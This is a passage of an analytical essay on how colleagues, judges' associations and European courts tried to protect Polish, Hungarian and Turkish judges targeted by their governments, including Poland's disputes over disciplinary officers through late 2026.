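In June 2018 Iustitia and Themis joined several human rights groups in founding the Justice Defence Committee, known by its Polish initials as KOS. Bojarski reports that over four years 91 lawyers working without pay took part in 156 proceedings against judges, and represented judges in 33 cases before the European Court of Human Rights and four before the EU Court of Justice. These figures do not show how many cases the lawyers won, but without such help a judge in Tuleya's position, facing five disciplinary inquiries in one year, would have had to pay for advice on each or answer the disciplinary officers alone.

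The associations sometimes went to court themselves. When the government accused Morawiec of working ineffectively as president of the Kraków regional court, Themis sued and won at first instance.

Iustitia also offered financial help to judges whose pay the disciplinary courts had cut. Paweł Juszczyszyn lost roughly 4,600 zlotys a month. If all six judges who later returned from suspension had lost as much, replacing the lost pay would have cost each Iustitia member about eight zlotys (less than two euros) a month. Colleagues could therefore cover nearly all of the financial loss while few judges were suspended, but they could not give those judges cases to hear.

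### Refusing to sit with judges involved in the smears

After Onet reported on the Piebiak messages in August 2019, some judges refused to work with colleagues named in the reports, according to an update from Iustitia (Stanek 2019). In Warsaw, Anna Bator-Ciesielska declined to hear an appeal alongside Przemysław Radzik, the deputy disciplinary officer, because she doubted that he could properly act as a judge. She also asked the EU Court of Justice whether a minister may assign judges to such panels on unclear criteria and withdraw them at will. Piotr Schab, Radzik's superior, opened an inquiry into her conduct of the hearing.

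Administrative judges in Warsaw who did not want to sit with Tomasz Szmydt had more success. The president of their court barred him from hearing cases until 28 September at the latest, citing the court's standing and the interests of the service. The law allowed Maciej Nawacki to remove Juszczyszyn from duty on almost the same grounds. No tribunal had found either judge guilty, but Szmydt was suspected of helping to harass other judges, while Juszczyszyn had issued an order in a case.

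Refusals of this kind can easily turn into personal feuds. Bojarski argues that legitimate resistance should oppose the attack on the courts rather than particular people, yet the methods he lists include refusing to greet colleagues or shake their hands. Bator-Ciesielska's refusal is easier to defend because the people whose appeal she was hearing had a right to an impartial panel, which refusing to shake Radzik's hand would have done nothing to protect.

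### Rulings that a suspension was void, and the role of court presidents

Several Polish courts ruled that the Disciplinary Chamber's suspensions had no legal effect, but a judge could return to work only if the court president cooperated. Notes from Poland (2022) reported that one court president, Joanna Przanowska-Tomaszek, ordered Tuleya's reinstatement, but Schab cancelled the order. *Statement on Igor Tuleya* (2022), by MEDEL, a European association of judges and prosecutors, attributed the reversal to a fight between factions of the ruling coalition, so she may not have acted out of solidarity.

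Other court presidents helped the minister, Ziobro. One of them, Walkowiak, suspended Maciej Rutkiewicz for a month in November 2021. In February 2022 Ziobro suspended Joanna Hetnarowicz-Sikora, a member of Iustitia's board. Her court president carried out the order during a court session, according to a protest by Iustitia (2022). MEDEL counted her as the eighth judge suspended for applying European law, a total that evidently includes suspensions of only a month.

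The president of the Warsaw Court of Appeal, however, refused to suspend a judge who had herself taken a risk for Tuleya.

### Marzanna Piekarska-Drążek

Marzanna Piekarska-Drążek had tried criminal cases for about thirty years and often spoke at demonstrations for targeted colleagues. In February 2021 she sat on the three-judge Court of Appeal panel that held that the Disciplinary Chamber had not effectively suspended Tuleya. According to ruleoflaw.pl, no ordinary Polish court had challenged the Chamber's legality before. Michał Lasota, the other deputy disciplinary officer, opened an inquiry into the ruling and asked the president of her court to suspend her, but the president did not.

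She then announced, relying on new judgments from the European courts in Strasbourg and Luxembourg, that she would not sit with judges appointed through the reformed National Council. In several cases she challenged the status of such judges, including Radzik, mostly in dissenting opinions. Lasota opened disciplinary proceedings over this and again asked for her to be suspended. When the court president again refused, Ziobro suspended her himself for a month in January 2022, claiming that she had damaged the court's standing and public trust in the courts.

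The president's refusals probably kept her at work for most of a year after the Tuleya ruling. They could not protect her for longer because the law also let the minister suspend her. By August 2022 the Court of Appeal had a new president, Schab.

The new Chamber of Professional Liability heard her case on 20 September 2022, long after the month was over. Two Supreme Court judges, Piotr Prusinowski and Jarosław Matras, defended her together with the lawyer Piotr Zemła. Piotr Gąciarek, who was still suspended, came to support her. She told the panel she did not accept it as a lawful court, partly because nobody knew how Małgorzata Manowska had chosen its temporary members. She then left the room. Lasota asked for an indefinite suspension, arguing that she wanted to decide for herself who could be a judge and would keep challenging her colleagues' appointments if she returned.

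The panel unanimously found that Justice Minister Zbigniew Ziobro had suspended Judge Piekarska-Drążek without grounds. Judge Małgorzata Wąsek-Wiaderek explained that Piekarska-Drążek had applied a Strasbourg judgment, as Supreme Court judges had also done, and had not meant to annoy or humiliate anyone. The panel then closed the case because the 30-day limit for reviewing the minister's decision had passed.

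Her defenders may have influenced how the panel dealt with the case. Days earlier, the same Chamber had closed the case of another judge, Adam Synakiewicz, on procedural grounds. Matras urged the panel to assess Ziobro's decision itself this time, and it did.

Piekarska-Drążek lost a month's work and faced a disciplinary case. Rule of Law in Poland reported that an ally of Ziobro also moved her from criminal cases to the labour division. Colleagues helped to limit the consequences of her solidarity, but she still faced worse than she would have for signing a statement.

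### Hungary: an official body defends its members

In November 2022 Hungary's National Judicial Council condemned the "insulting attacks" on Tamás Matusik and Csaba Vasvári during the press campaign over their embassy visit, and concluded that they had committed no ethical offence. According to Telex, János Bánáti, the head of the Hungarian bar association, also called the attacks unjust.

The council's finding directly answered the claim that the two had misbehaved, and judges had elected most of the council's members. But András Zs. Varga, the Kúria's president and a council member, maintained his objections at the meeting. Readers who did not know the details would have seen the country's most senior judge disagreeing with his colleagues. The articles continued after the council's statement.

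The largest judges' association, MABIE, was more cautious. Gyöngyi writes that MABIE can intervene when someone publicly attacks a judge but had not done so recently. A Hungarian judge interviewed for Puleo and Coman's *Explaining judges’ opposition when judicial independence is undermined* (2023) recalled that the association had expressed concern about brutal attacks on individuals, and complained that the government could buy its support by raising salaries.

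Gyöngyi traces this caution to the 1990s, when presidents of regional courts represented the association in talks about new laws on the judiciary. The 1997 legislation then gave court presidents most of the seats on the body that ran the courts. An association so close to court management was an unlikely place to organise resistance to it. Puleo and Coman found that Hungarian judges voiced their opposition more often through the National Judicial Council.

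### Turkey: YARSAV and Murat Arslan

Turkey's first independent association of judges and prosecutors, YARSAV, had more than 1,500 members, according to a statement in Judges for Judges' *Murat Arslan, president of Yarsav*. The government dissolved it by decree on 23 July 2016, eight days after the coup attempt began. Al-Monitor (2016) reported that the justice ministry then wrote to the international bodies YARSAV belonged to and asked them to admit another group in its place.

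YARSAV's president, Murat Arslan, worked at the Court of Accounts, which audits public spending, and had earlier been a rapporteur at the Constitutional Court. He lost his job in July 2016. Bianet reported that police detained him on 19 October and that he was jailed a week later to await trial on a charge of belonging to the Gülen movement. Bianet's *Former YARSAV Chair Murat Arslan Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison* reports that an Ankara court convicted him on 18 January 2019, after refusing his lawyers' request for new judges. They had argued that the panel was no longer independent. The Constitutional Court declared his complaint inadmissible in 2020. In December 2025 Turkish Minute quoted supporters who said he had been in prison for nine years.

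Arslan led the judges' association YARSAV, but the court convicted him of belonging to a terrorist organisation, so his conviction alone does not prove that the authorities pursued him because of the association. They had already closed it, however, and his colleagues could no longer use its members, money or contacts to defend him.

### Why solidarity held in Poland

| | Poland | Hungary | Turkey |
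|---|---|---|---|
| Judges targeted at once | Usually one or a few | 274 forced into retirement by a 2011 law; later, individual judges in the press | 2,735 judges and prosecutors suspended in one day |
| Main association | Iustitia became more combative | MABIE survived but stayed cautious | The government closed YARSAV |
| Typical threat | Suspension and a pay cut | Smears and a stalled career | Dismissal and prison |

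Colleagues have limited money and time, so how much they can help each person depends on how many are targeted. In Turkey about 30 per cent of judges and prosecutors lost their posts. To replace the full salaries of those dismissed, each remaining colleague would have had to give up around 43 per cent of their own.

Judges who helped detained colleagues also risked prison. The evidence against Alparslan Altan had included his social contacts, so a judge who raised money for a colleague might reasonably have feared arrest.

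The effect of speed is harder to judge, but sudden change probably encourages resistance only if the people who would organise it keep their jobs and their freedom. Puleo and Coman argue that sudden change provokes judges, while gradual change gives a government time to build loyalties among them. In their account, Law and Justice united Polish judges by openly breaking the constitution, while Fidesz moved more gradually and kept an appearance of legality. But the Turkish purge was faster than anything in Poland and met much less organised resistance. Gyöngyi attributes part of the quiet among Hungarian judges to the early and rapid forced retirement of their senior colleagues.

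Puleo and Coman also point to the hierarchy in Hungary's judiciary, where judges had long depended on their superiors for promotion. Interviewees described a "bureaucratic" mentality that existed before Fidesz took office. Gyöngyi adds that Polish judges had an older tradition of organising. By some estimates, about 1,000 of Poland's 3,000 judges joined the judicial branch of Solidarity, the trade union movement that opposed the communist government.

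Active associations are not enough when judges are divided, as they were in Romania over changes to the justice laws between 2017 and 2019. The Romanian Judges' Forum held silent protests, while the rival National Union of Judges insisted that problems should be solved through institutions and "not in the streets".

The evidence for these explanations is thin. Puleo and Coman interviewed four judges in each of the three countries and surveyed members of judges' associations in 2022. They analysed answers from 175 Polish and 67 Romanian judges but received no completed questionnaire from Hungary. Nearly 90 per cent of the Polish respondents had taken some action against the government's changes. But Iustitia distributed the survey, and members who cared about the subject were the most likely to answer. With only a few countries to compare, researchers also cannot separate the effect of speed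 from that of hierarchy or the threat of prison.

### The objection that organised judges look partisan

A judge who marches against a government's law may later have to decide a case in which that government is a party, and a government supporter might well doubt that the hearing will be fair. Defenders of the Polish changes described the protesting judges as a caste protecting its own influence. Some evidence helps their case. The Polish judges in Puleo and Coman's survey were, on average, further left than Law and Justice, more liberal on same-sex marriage and more pro-EU, and Waldemar Żurek was later appointed justice minister.

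The associations tried to reduce this problem by keeping their distance from opposition parties, including their members of the European Parliament. Their defenders also argue that judges may sometimes have a duty to speak. Bojarski cites a 2010 report by the European network of judicial councils, which suggested that this duty can override a judge's usual restraint when democracy and fundamental freedoms are in danger. The report came out five years before Law and Justice took office, so it was not written to excuse the Polish protests.

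Bojarski accepts that judges may mistake a sensible reform for an attack, or call it one because they dislike change. He therefore proposes that resistance is justified only if the government's measures break the state's own legal standards and independent national and international bodies eventually confirm this. The Polish judges met that test, because both European courts ruled against central parts of the new system.

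The test's weakness is that confirmation may take years. Polish judges had to decide whether to boycott the election of the reformed National Council well before the EU Court of Justice explained how to assess that council's independence. Very few stood as candidates, and parliament filled the seats anyway.

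## What international attention did for the people targeted

The EU Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights both eventually sided with Polish judges who defied the Disciplinary Chamber, but that support alone did not get the judges reinstated. The EU court issued orders against the Chamber in April 2020 and July 2021, yet none of the six judges suspended over rulings they had made returned for good until May 2022. All six returned while Law and Justice was still in power, so their reinstatement did not require an election.

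### The interim order of April 2020

An interim order tells a government what to do while a case is still pending. The European Commission, which enforces EU law, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union for one against the Chamber on 23 January 2020, and the court granted it on 8 April. The court's press release, *Poland must immediately suspend the application of the national provisions* (2020), explains the decision. The Commission had to show that its case was plausible at first sight and that waiting for a final judgment would do serious and irreparable harm. The court found such harm because the mere prospect of disciplinary proceedings before a body that might not be independent was likely to affect judges' own independence.

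Poland told the Commission on 8 May that it had complied with the Court of Justice's order, according to Agence Europe's *Warsaw to comply with Court of Justice of EU request*. It largely had, since the Chamber gave no disciplinary rulings on judges until July 2021. The order may well have saved some judges from dismissal, though nobody can say which ones.

But the order covered only disciplinary cases, not requests to lift a judge's immunity. The Muzzle Act, which gave the Chamber the first decision on those requests, took effect on 14 February 2020, three weeks after the Commission had asked for the order. That November, the Chamber used an immunity case to suspend Igor Tuleya. The Commission did not sue over the Muzzle Act until April 2021, more than thirteen months after it took effect. The court issued a second order fifteen weeks later, so most of the delay that hurt Tuleya came before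 the case reached the court.

### July 2021 and the daily fine

The EU Court's order of 14 July 2021 required Poland to stop the Disciplinary Chamber's work on immunity cases and suspend its earlier decisions, including those against Tuleya and Paweł Juszczyszyn. The next day the EU Court gave its final judgment against the disciplinary system. Both men should have been back at work within days, but their court presidents refused to admit them. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal had ruled, also on 14 July, that the EU Court had no power to issue interim orders about Polish courts. Małgorzata Bednarek, a member of the Disciplinary Chamber, had put the question to the Tribunal.

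In August, Małgorzata Manowska, the First President of the Supreme Court, began to hold back new cases against judges, but she let the Chamber's members decide whether to continue with those they already had. The Commission asked for a fine in September. On 27 October the vice-president of the Court of Justice of the European Union set it at a million euros a day and specifically mentioned the cases that Manowska had left to the Chamber. The amount reflected Poland's ability to pay, according to the Court's *As it has not suspended the application of the provisions* (2021). Poland owed the fine to the Commission, and the suspended judges received none of it.

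The Chamber continued to hold hearings after the July rulings. Mazur (2022), in *Challenging the principles of primacy and direct applicability of EU law*, counted 152 hearings on 57 working days in the following six months. Four of the Chamber's six indefinite suspensions over rulings came after the fine had begun.

| Judge | Chamber's suspension | Pay cut | Suspension ended | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
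| Paweł Juszczyszyn | 4 February 2020 | 40% | 23 May 2022 | 839 |
| Igor Tuleya | 18 November 2020 | 25% | 29 November 2022 | 741 |
| Maciej Ferek | 16 November 2021 | 50% | 28 March 2023 | 497 |
| Piotr Gąciarek | 24 November 2021 | 40% | 18 January 2023 | 420 |
| Maciej Rutkiewicz | 15 December 2021 | 40% | Before 28 March 2023 | Fewer than 468 |
| Krzysztof Chmielewski | 5 January 2022 | 25% | Before 28 March 2023 | Fewer than 447 |

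The July rulings also put more judges in danger, because the EU Court gave them a legal argument well before anyone could protect them for using it. Mazur, a Kraków judge, counts ten judges whom the justice minister and court presidents suspended for a month each between September 2021 and February 2022 because they had acted on what the European courts said about the Chamber or about newly appointed colleagues. He is hardly neutral, since the disciplinary officers were investigating him too, but he gives a date and a reason for each suspension.

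Obeying the court was risky for managers too. Paweł Krygielski, the vice-president who let Juszczyszyn back into the Olsztyn court in December 2021, lost that post the same day. Eight days later, a deputy disciplinary officer opened an inquiry into him.

### The condition attached to recovery money

In the second half of 2021, ruleoflaw.pl reports, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen required Poland to reinstate all the judges the Chamber had suspended before it could receive its share of the EU's pandemic recovery fund. In its recovery plan, Poland had promised them only a review of their cases.

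Billions of euros depended on this and other conditions. The fine had reached roughly 250 million euros by the time the Chamber closed in July 2022, far less than the fund. Poland's government could evidently tolerate fines for some time. When this one began, the country was already facing a fine of 500,000 euros a day in another dispute, according to Notes from Poland's *Poland fined €1 million a day by EU* (2021).

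### What moved the Polish government

The fine cannot explain the first promise to close the Chamber, which Jarosław Kaczyński, the chairman of Law and Justice, made on 7 August 2021, a month before the Commission asked for a fine. He said that he did not recognise the EU Court's rulings and that the Chamber had failed to live up to expectations. That may have been true, since its members kept disagreeing with one another. But he spoke about three weeks after the July judgment, and a politician who was giving way would want to say something similar.

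No bill followed for months. Zbigniew Ziobro, the justice minister, rejected what he called the EU's "dictate", and the government had no majority without his small party. In December Prime Minister Mateusz Morawiecki, apparently bargaining, said that the pace would depend "on how we are treated by the European Commission".

News reports at the time differed on whether the daily fines or the frozen funds influenced the government. Malay Mail (2022) said the government had backtracked when faced with the fines. Notes from Poland's *Judge critical of Polish government's judicial reforms has suspension overturned* (2023) described the new Chamber of Professional Liability as part of an effort to unlock the funds. The funds seem the better explanation, because they were worth much more than the fines and the wish to receive them divided the government. Gera, reporting for the Associated Press,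 wrote that some officials wanted a compromise to get the money while Ziobro held out. However, the fines were in force while the funds were frozen, so they may have helped.

Other factors may also have contributed. Adam Roch, who ended Juszczyszyn's suspension, had already refused to suspend him in 2019, before any outside order. The judges who cleared Tuleya had their own legal reasons. The Free Courts Foundation's *Newsletter* (2022) called his return a victory for civil resistance, and without the judges' protests and lawsuits the Commission would have had much less to act on. Poland was taking in large numbers of refugees from Ukraine in spring 2022, which must have made the recovery money more attractive.

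The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg ruled too late to have caused the returns. It deliberated on *Juszczyszyn v. Poland* (2022) on 6 September 2022, more than three months after Juszczyszyn's suspension had ended. It first discussed Tuleya's complaint on 29 November 2022, the day the new Chamber reinstated him. He received 36,000 euros seven months later, according to JURIST's *ECHR rules suspension of Poland judge violated European rights convention* (2023).

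In August 2022, Piotr Schab cancelled Tuleya's return to work, even though the government by then had a strong financial reason to allow it. Notes from Poland reported that Kaczyński had just accused the EU of breaking its promise to release the withheld funds. Schab owed his career to Ziobro and was not responsible for replacing the missing billions. Withholding EU money could put pressure on the prime minister but had little effect on the people who decided whether a judge was given an office and cases.

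### A thousand judgments for Turkish judges and prosecutors

The European Court of Human Rights could rule that Turkey had violated someone's rights and award compensation, but it could not withhold billions from the country. It had to leave enforcement to the Committee of Ministers, which is made up of the governments of the Council of Europe's member states.

The judgments were slow. Alparslan Altan's came 33 months after his arrest, and the 427 people in the *Turan* case waited more than five years. The wait was at least eight years in the *Elibol* case, which is covered in the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *ECtHR faults Turkey for pretrial detention of 51 judges, prosecutors*. After a ruling for 144 judges and prosecutors, the centre's *ECtHR faults Turkey for detaining 144 judges and prosecutors* put the total number of successful applicants at 1,073. The centre is a rights group founded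 by exiled Turkish journalists, but it lists the judgments behind its total.

Each person in these three group cases received 5,000 euros, and in *Elibol* the court refused compensation for lost earnings. If all 1,073 received the same amount, Turkey owed them about 5.4 million euros in total, a sum that Poland's fine reached in less than six days.

These judgments are not known to have led to any release or reinstatement. Turkish courts had released some people to await trial nearly two years before the Altan judgment. The rulings were of limited use to those still in prison because they concerned the initial detention, and by then many people had been convicted and were serving sentences. Haşim Güney, a former judge of the Supreme Administrative Court and one of the 51 in *Elibol*, had been sentenced to ten years. Turkey's highest courts had also rejected the European Court of Human Rights'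 reasoning.

Winning in a Turkish court did not necessarily help either. A law of February 2014 removed senior staff of the HSYK, as Turkey's judicial council was then called. The Constitutional Court struck down 19 of the law's provisions, but not retroactively, so nobody got a post back. JURIST's *Europe rights court faults Türkiye for denying judges access to legal recourse* reports that the European Court of Human Rights awarded 7,800 euros each to 42 judges and prosecutors who had lost their positions under the law. The award came in January 2025, almost eleven years after parliament passed the law.

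In February 2022 the Committee of Ministers opened a rare infringement procedure against Turkey for failing to carry out a judgment on Osman Kavala, a jailed philanthropist. The procedure was still under way when the court decided *Elibol*.

A bigger fine alone might not have changed Turkey's conduct. Its government said the judges it had jailed belonged to the organisation behind a deadly coup attempt, and it might have paid a great deal to keep them off the bench. Poland's government never made a comparable claim about Juszczyszyn.

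### The US embassy's statement in Hungary

In autumn 2022, Hungarian newspapers used Csaba Vasvári and Tamás Matusik's meeting with the US ambassador as a pretext to accuse them of collaborating with a foreign power.

The embassy replied on 3 November, the day after the National Judicial Council discussed the meeting. It said that such meetings were normal diplomacy and that Hungary held them too. Business Recorder reported that the embassy called the coverage a "coordinated media attack" and said its apparent aim was to frighten people who wanted contact with American representatives. The embassy also said that interfering in such contact did not help relations between the two countries.

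This answered the accusation directly, but it came from the United States, so readers who already thought the judges were working for the Americans now saw the Americans defending them. The last remark also turned an argument about two judges into one about relations between Washington and Budapest, which the Hungarian government was happy to have.

The evidence that the statement made things worse is weak. More officials criticised the judges after it, but the president of the Kúria and the chairman of parliament's justice committee had already done so, and the campaign would probably have continued without it.

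The ambassador's tweet, with photographs of the meeting, probably did more harm, because the campaign started from it. The judges' earlier visit to the embassy had caused no comparable row. Diplomats who want to support a judge should let the judge decide whether to make the meeting public, since the judge will face the press coverage.

The Polish government also tried to turn attention to foreigners. In December 2021 Ziobro claimed that the demand to abolish the Chamber really came from Berlin, and days later prosecutors opened a case about the conduct of the EU Court's own judges. The suspended judges still got their jobs back. Governments may find it harder to sustain patriotic indignation when it costs them billions. In the Hungarian case, the embassy had no comparable money to withhold, and no one had been suspended.

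### The cases compared

The table counts the months from the measure to the first judgment by a European court in that person's own case.

| Person or group | Measure | Months | Money awarded | Back at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, Latvia | Barred from duties | 12 | None | Yes, because of the judgment |
| Paweł Juszczyszyn, Poland | Suspension | 32 | €30,000 | Yes, before the judgment |
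| Igor Tuleya, Poland | Suspension, loss of immunity | 32 | €36,000 | Yes, before the judgment |
| Beata Morawiec, Poland | Suspension, loss of immunity | 64 | Damages for non-financial harm | Yes, before the judgment |
| Waldemar Żurek, Poland | Audit of his finances | 62 | €25,000, including costs | Never suspended as a judge |
| Alparslan Altan, Turkey | Detention | 33 | Nothing for lost earnings | No |
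| Turan and 426 others, Turkey | Detention | 64 | €5,000 each | None known |
| Elibol and 50 others, Turkey | Detention | At least 96 | €5,000 each | None known |
| 42 judges and prosecutors, Turkey | Loss of post under the 2014 law | About 131 | €7,800 each | No |
| Vasvári and Matusik, Hungary | Press campaign | No judgment | None | Never suspended |

Rimšēvičs, the Latvian central bank governor, is the only person here who returned to office because of an outside judgment. He could go directly to the court in Luxembourg, while Polish judges had to hope that the Commission would sue and that Poland would then obey. Morawiec did not have to wait for either, because the Disciplinary Chamber's appeal panel restored her immunity and, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Court of Human Rights*, her withheld salary.

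### What attention needs in order to protect someone

Outside help works best before a suspension begins. By March 2023 several Polish judges had interim orders from the European Court of Human Rights that protected them from panels containing newly appointed judges, so the new Chamber was not hearing some of the suspension requests. Ferek could not get one because, according to ruleoflaw.pl, the court did not grant them to judges already suspended under a decision that was not yet final. These orders were not always obeyed. In January 2023 three judges took legal action against Schab because he had ignored an order to halt their transfers.

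Pressure also has to reach the person who can stop the measure. On 29 November 2021, the Disciplinary Chamber was due to decide whether to suspend Agnieszka Niklas-Bibik, a judge in Słupsk. That morning she wrote to Manowska, cited the European rulings and asked her to take the case away from the Chamber. An hour before the hearing, Manowska had the files. Mazur thinks she feared disciplinary or even criminal liability later, because after a personal warning she could not claim ignorance. He doubts that she had come to respect EU law. If he is right, fear of personal liability protected Niklas-Bibik that morning better than the penalty of a million euros a day had protected Ferek two weeks earlier.

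For international attention to help the people targeted, they must be few enough to follow by name. People in Brussels could check whether six Polish judges were hearing cases again, but they could not do the same for four thousand dismissed Turkish judges and prosecutors.

A government can still meet a condition narrowly. Juszczyszyn returned to a division he had not chosen, and Tuleya returned without his immunity. In the autumn of 2021 the president of the Kraków regional court moved four judges, including Morawiec, to other divisions after they said they would question the status of newly appointed colleagues. None of this counted as suspension. A useful condition would therefore require a return to the judge's old division, full back pay and restored immunity, and set a date by which an outsider could watch the judge hear a case.

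## Proceedings against the accusers after a change of government

Piotr Schab, Przemysław Radzik and Michał Lasota, who had run the disciplinary cases against Polish judges, kept their posts for more than a year after Law and Justice lost power in December 2023. The new government, which had inherited the justice minister's wide powers over judges and prosecutors, wanted to remove them and hold them to account. Waldemar Żurek, one of the judges the three men's office had pursued, became justice minister in July 2025.

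### The dismissals of 2025

Adam Bodnar, Żurek's predecessor, at first planned to let the officers finish their four-year terms, because the law had no provision for dismissing them early. But in April 2025 he dismissed Radzik and Schab on the grounds that they lacked the "impeccable character" the law requires of judges. Żurek dismissed Lasota on 29 July, soon after taking office.

A minister who can end a fixed term over somebody's character could use that power against almost anyone. Character is no more precise a standard than "dignity of the office", which these officers had used to charge judges. But Bodnar had better evidence than they usually had, including the Strasbourg judgment on Igor Tuleya and the published emails from the smear campaign.

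All three men called their dismissals unlawful and stayed in their offices, next to the National Council of the Judiciary. The Council's chair, Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka, protected them, according to OKO.press, a news site that openly sides with the judges the three men had targeted. Joanna Raczkowska, who became chief disciplinary officer in September 2025, worked from a room that a Warsaw court had lent her. She opened an inquiry into Schab's continued use of the official stamp and title. Schab also faced disciplinary charges for speaking at a congress held by the party of Grzegorz Braun, a far-right politician.

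Poland now had two rival disciplinary offices, and a dispute at a court in Olsztyn illustrates the effect. Tomasz Koszewski, who as local disciplinary officer had pursued Paweł Juszczyszyn, was scheduling one case a month while nearly 150 waited. He argued that about 100 of them should have gone to colleagues because he had been on sick leave for more than half a year. The court's new president, Rafał Jerka, withheld his pay for March and April 2026, until the president of the appeal court in Białystok reversed the decision. Radzik opened a disciplinary case against Jerka over his treatment of Koszewski, and Jerka requested one against Koszewski. Koszewski's colleagues had good reason to be angry, but by stopping a judge's pay on his own authority, Jerka used one of the methods that Juszczyszyn's supporters had objected to.

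### Two answers from the Supreme Court

The Supreme Court's Chamber of Professional Liability first ruled on the dismissals on 8 December 2025. (OKO.press dates the ruling to 2024, which must be a slip, since the dismissals came in 2025. Schab gives the year as 2025 in Rzeczpospolita's *Sędzia Schab o „ponurym obrazku”: Nie są sędziami TK, próbują zająć miejsca*.) A panel of two judges and a lay judge held that the minister could not dismiss the officers, because no statute gave him that power. If the officers broke the law, the authorities could suspend, discipline or prosecute them, and a court could eventually expel them from the profession.

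On 11 February 2026 Barbara Skoczkowska, sitting alone in the same Chamber, held the opposite. The case concerned a judge from the Piotrków area who had signed an appeal for international monitoring of the 2020 presidential election. OKO.press reports that 1,278 judges signed it, but a local disciplinary officer charged only a dozen or so, all from the officer's own area. Raczkowska had since dismissed that officer, who still wanted to take part in the cases, so Skoczkowska had to decide who the chief disciplinary officer was.

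She accepted that parliament had deliberately left out any power to dismiss the chief officer and the deputies. But she reasoned that the constitution protects a fixed term without making anyone impossible to remove. Even the president of the central bank can lose office early under certain conditions.

Her principle is sensible, since an officer who fell gravely ill or committed a crime would otherwise keep the post until the term ended. But the central bank is an awkward comparison, because the law there sets the conditions in advance, while here the minister supplied his own. The December panel's route would have avoided that problem, but it was slow, and the officers would have controlled their case files in the meantime. A single judge's ruling also did not clearly outrank one by three members of the same Chamber.

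### Piebiak, Schab and the personal data cases in July 2026

Łukasz Piebiak, the former deputy minister at the centre of the smear campaign, had gone back to being a judge. Żurek ordered him off duty, but the Supreme Court set the order aside on 2 July 2026 for lack of sufficient grounds, according to Do Rzeczy's *Porażka Żurka. Sąd Najwyższy uchylił zarządzenie ministra* (2026). Five days later the court refused Żurek's request to lift Schab's immunity over remarks at a 2022 press conference that had allegedly defamed Żurek, according to Do Rzeczy's *Porażka Żurka. Przegrał w Sądzie Najwyższym* (2026).

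On 24 July Żurek announced disciplinary proceedings against Radzik and two other judges, Jakub Iwaniec and Rafał Puchalski. According to his summary, quoted in Wprost's *Żurek przekazał pilną decyzję. „Niezależność sądów wymaga odpowiedzialności”* (2026), the charges include unlawful use of personal data, disclosure of official information, passing documents to unauthorised people, and attempts to discredit independent judges.

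These charges address the harm done by the smear campaign most directly. A judge's duties do not require giving colleagues' personal details to outsiders, and documents or emails can prove who did it. The weakness is that the public account of the charges came from a minister who had himself been a target of the campaign.

### The order of 14 October 2026

On 9 October prosecutors asked the Supreme Court for permission to charge Schab, Radzik and Lasota with abuse of power. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Schab, Radzik i Lasota mieli podszywać się pod rzeczników dyscyplinarnych sędziów* (2026), prosecutors suspect all three of posing as disciplinary officers after their dismissal. Lasota, for example, had continued to attend Supreme Court hearings in that role. Prosecutors also suspect Radzik of hiding case files and refusing to hand them over.

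Five days later Żurek took the three men off duty at the Warsaw Court of Appeal for up to a month. His ministry cited the prosecutors' requests and the need to protect the standing of the court and the important interests of the service. It added that the order did not prejudge anyone's guilt. Żurek was less careful in his own post, where he declared that "the time of impunity is over".

He also wrote that prosecutors should ask the Chamber of Professional Liability to exclude judges appointed through the reformed National Council from the case, and that he would not allow people without a proper mandate to decide on immunity. European judgments support his doubts about such appointments, but a minister who announces in advance which judges he will accept makes it easy to dismiss an unwelcome ruling.

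Przemysław Rosati, the head of the Polish bar council, confirmed that the law allows such an order but said the minister "may, but does not have to" use it. In Wprost's *Minister Żurek odsunął sędziów od orzekania. Prezes NRA komentuje* (2026), he said the case sounded serious and that the final decision belonged to the court.

Schab said he would obey, but argued that the provision is for emergencies and that he had openly acted as disciplinary officer since his supposed dismissal in April 2025. The Supreme Court had admitted him to its hearings during that time. Lawyers' associations were more critical. *Kolejne szykany Żurka wobec sędziów. ″Represje zamiast prawa″* (2026), from Niezalezna.pl, an outlet hostile to the government, quotes one group as saying that the executive cannot remove judges because it dislikes their interpretation of the law. Another asked when a politician's announcement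 had begun to replace a court's verdict.

Schab is an unlikely person to make this argument, because he enforced Tuleya's suspension himself, but his point about urgency is a good one. The only recent development was the request from the prosecutors, who answer to Żurek as prosecutor general. By late November no ruling on the men's immunity had become public, and it was unclear whether they had gone back to hearing cases when the month ran out.

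### Dagmara Pawełczyk-Woicka

On 23 October Żurek announced a disciplinary case against Pawełczyk-Woicka. In October 2021, as a court president in Kraków, she had taken Maciej Ferek off duty after he refused to make an appeal court judgment enforceable because of how one of its judges had been appointed. A deputy disciplinary officer at the Kraków appeal court accused her of acting without factual grounds and in obvious breach of the law. She had allegedly misused the same provision that Żurek relied on nine days before he announced the case.

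In Rzeczpospolita's *Dyscyplinarka dla byłej szefowej KRS. Pawełczyk-Woicka* (2026), Pawełczyk-Woicka called the case absurd because, she said, Ferek's refusal had prevented a litigant from collecting what a final judgment awarded, and the law at the time set the harshest penalties for such rulings. She said it had been her duty to remove him and notify the disciplinary court, which could have cancelled her order but suspended him instead.

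That court was the Disciplinary Chamber, so its approval counts for little. The chamber's successor set her order aside in March 2023. But an order is not normally a disciplinary offence just because a higher body decides it was wrong.

### The Constitutional Tribunal in November

Bogdan Święczkowski headed the State Prosecutor's Office from 2016 to 2022, when it pursued Tuleya, and later became president of the Constitutional Tribunal. He refused to let five judges elected by the current parliament start work there because they had not taken their oath before President Nawrocki. He argued in Rzeczpospolita's *„Jeśli mam siedzieć, to za przestępstwa, których nie popełniłem”. Święczkowski odpowiada prokuraturze* that he would have committed a crime by admitting them.

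On 30 October one of the five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, took charge of the Tribunal as its supposedly longest-serving judge. She ordered Święczkowski and his deputy, Bartłomiej Sochański, off duty for a month. Nawrocki called this a takeover by force. The same day, the Tribunal received prosecutors' requests to lift both men's immunity, according to Rzeczpospolita's *TK* (2026).

The two men turned to the Supreme Court, which first declared that it had no jurisdiction and then, on 10 November, set both orders aside. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowskiego czeka sąd dyscyplinarny w TK. Sędzia Korwin-Piotrowska podała termin* (2026), Korwin-Piotrowska replied that the ruling had no effect because only the Tribunal can discipline its own members. In Rzeczpospolita's *Święczkowski wróci na stanowisko prezesa TK?*, Supreme Court judge Michał Laskowski said that a hunting association's court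 might as well have made the ruling. His colleague Aleksander Stępkowski thought that the ruling should have let both men return, but doubted that the police would respect it.

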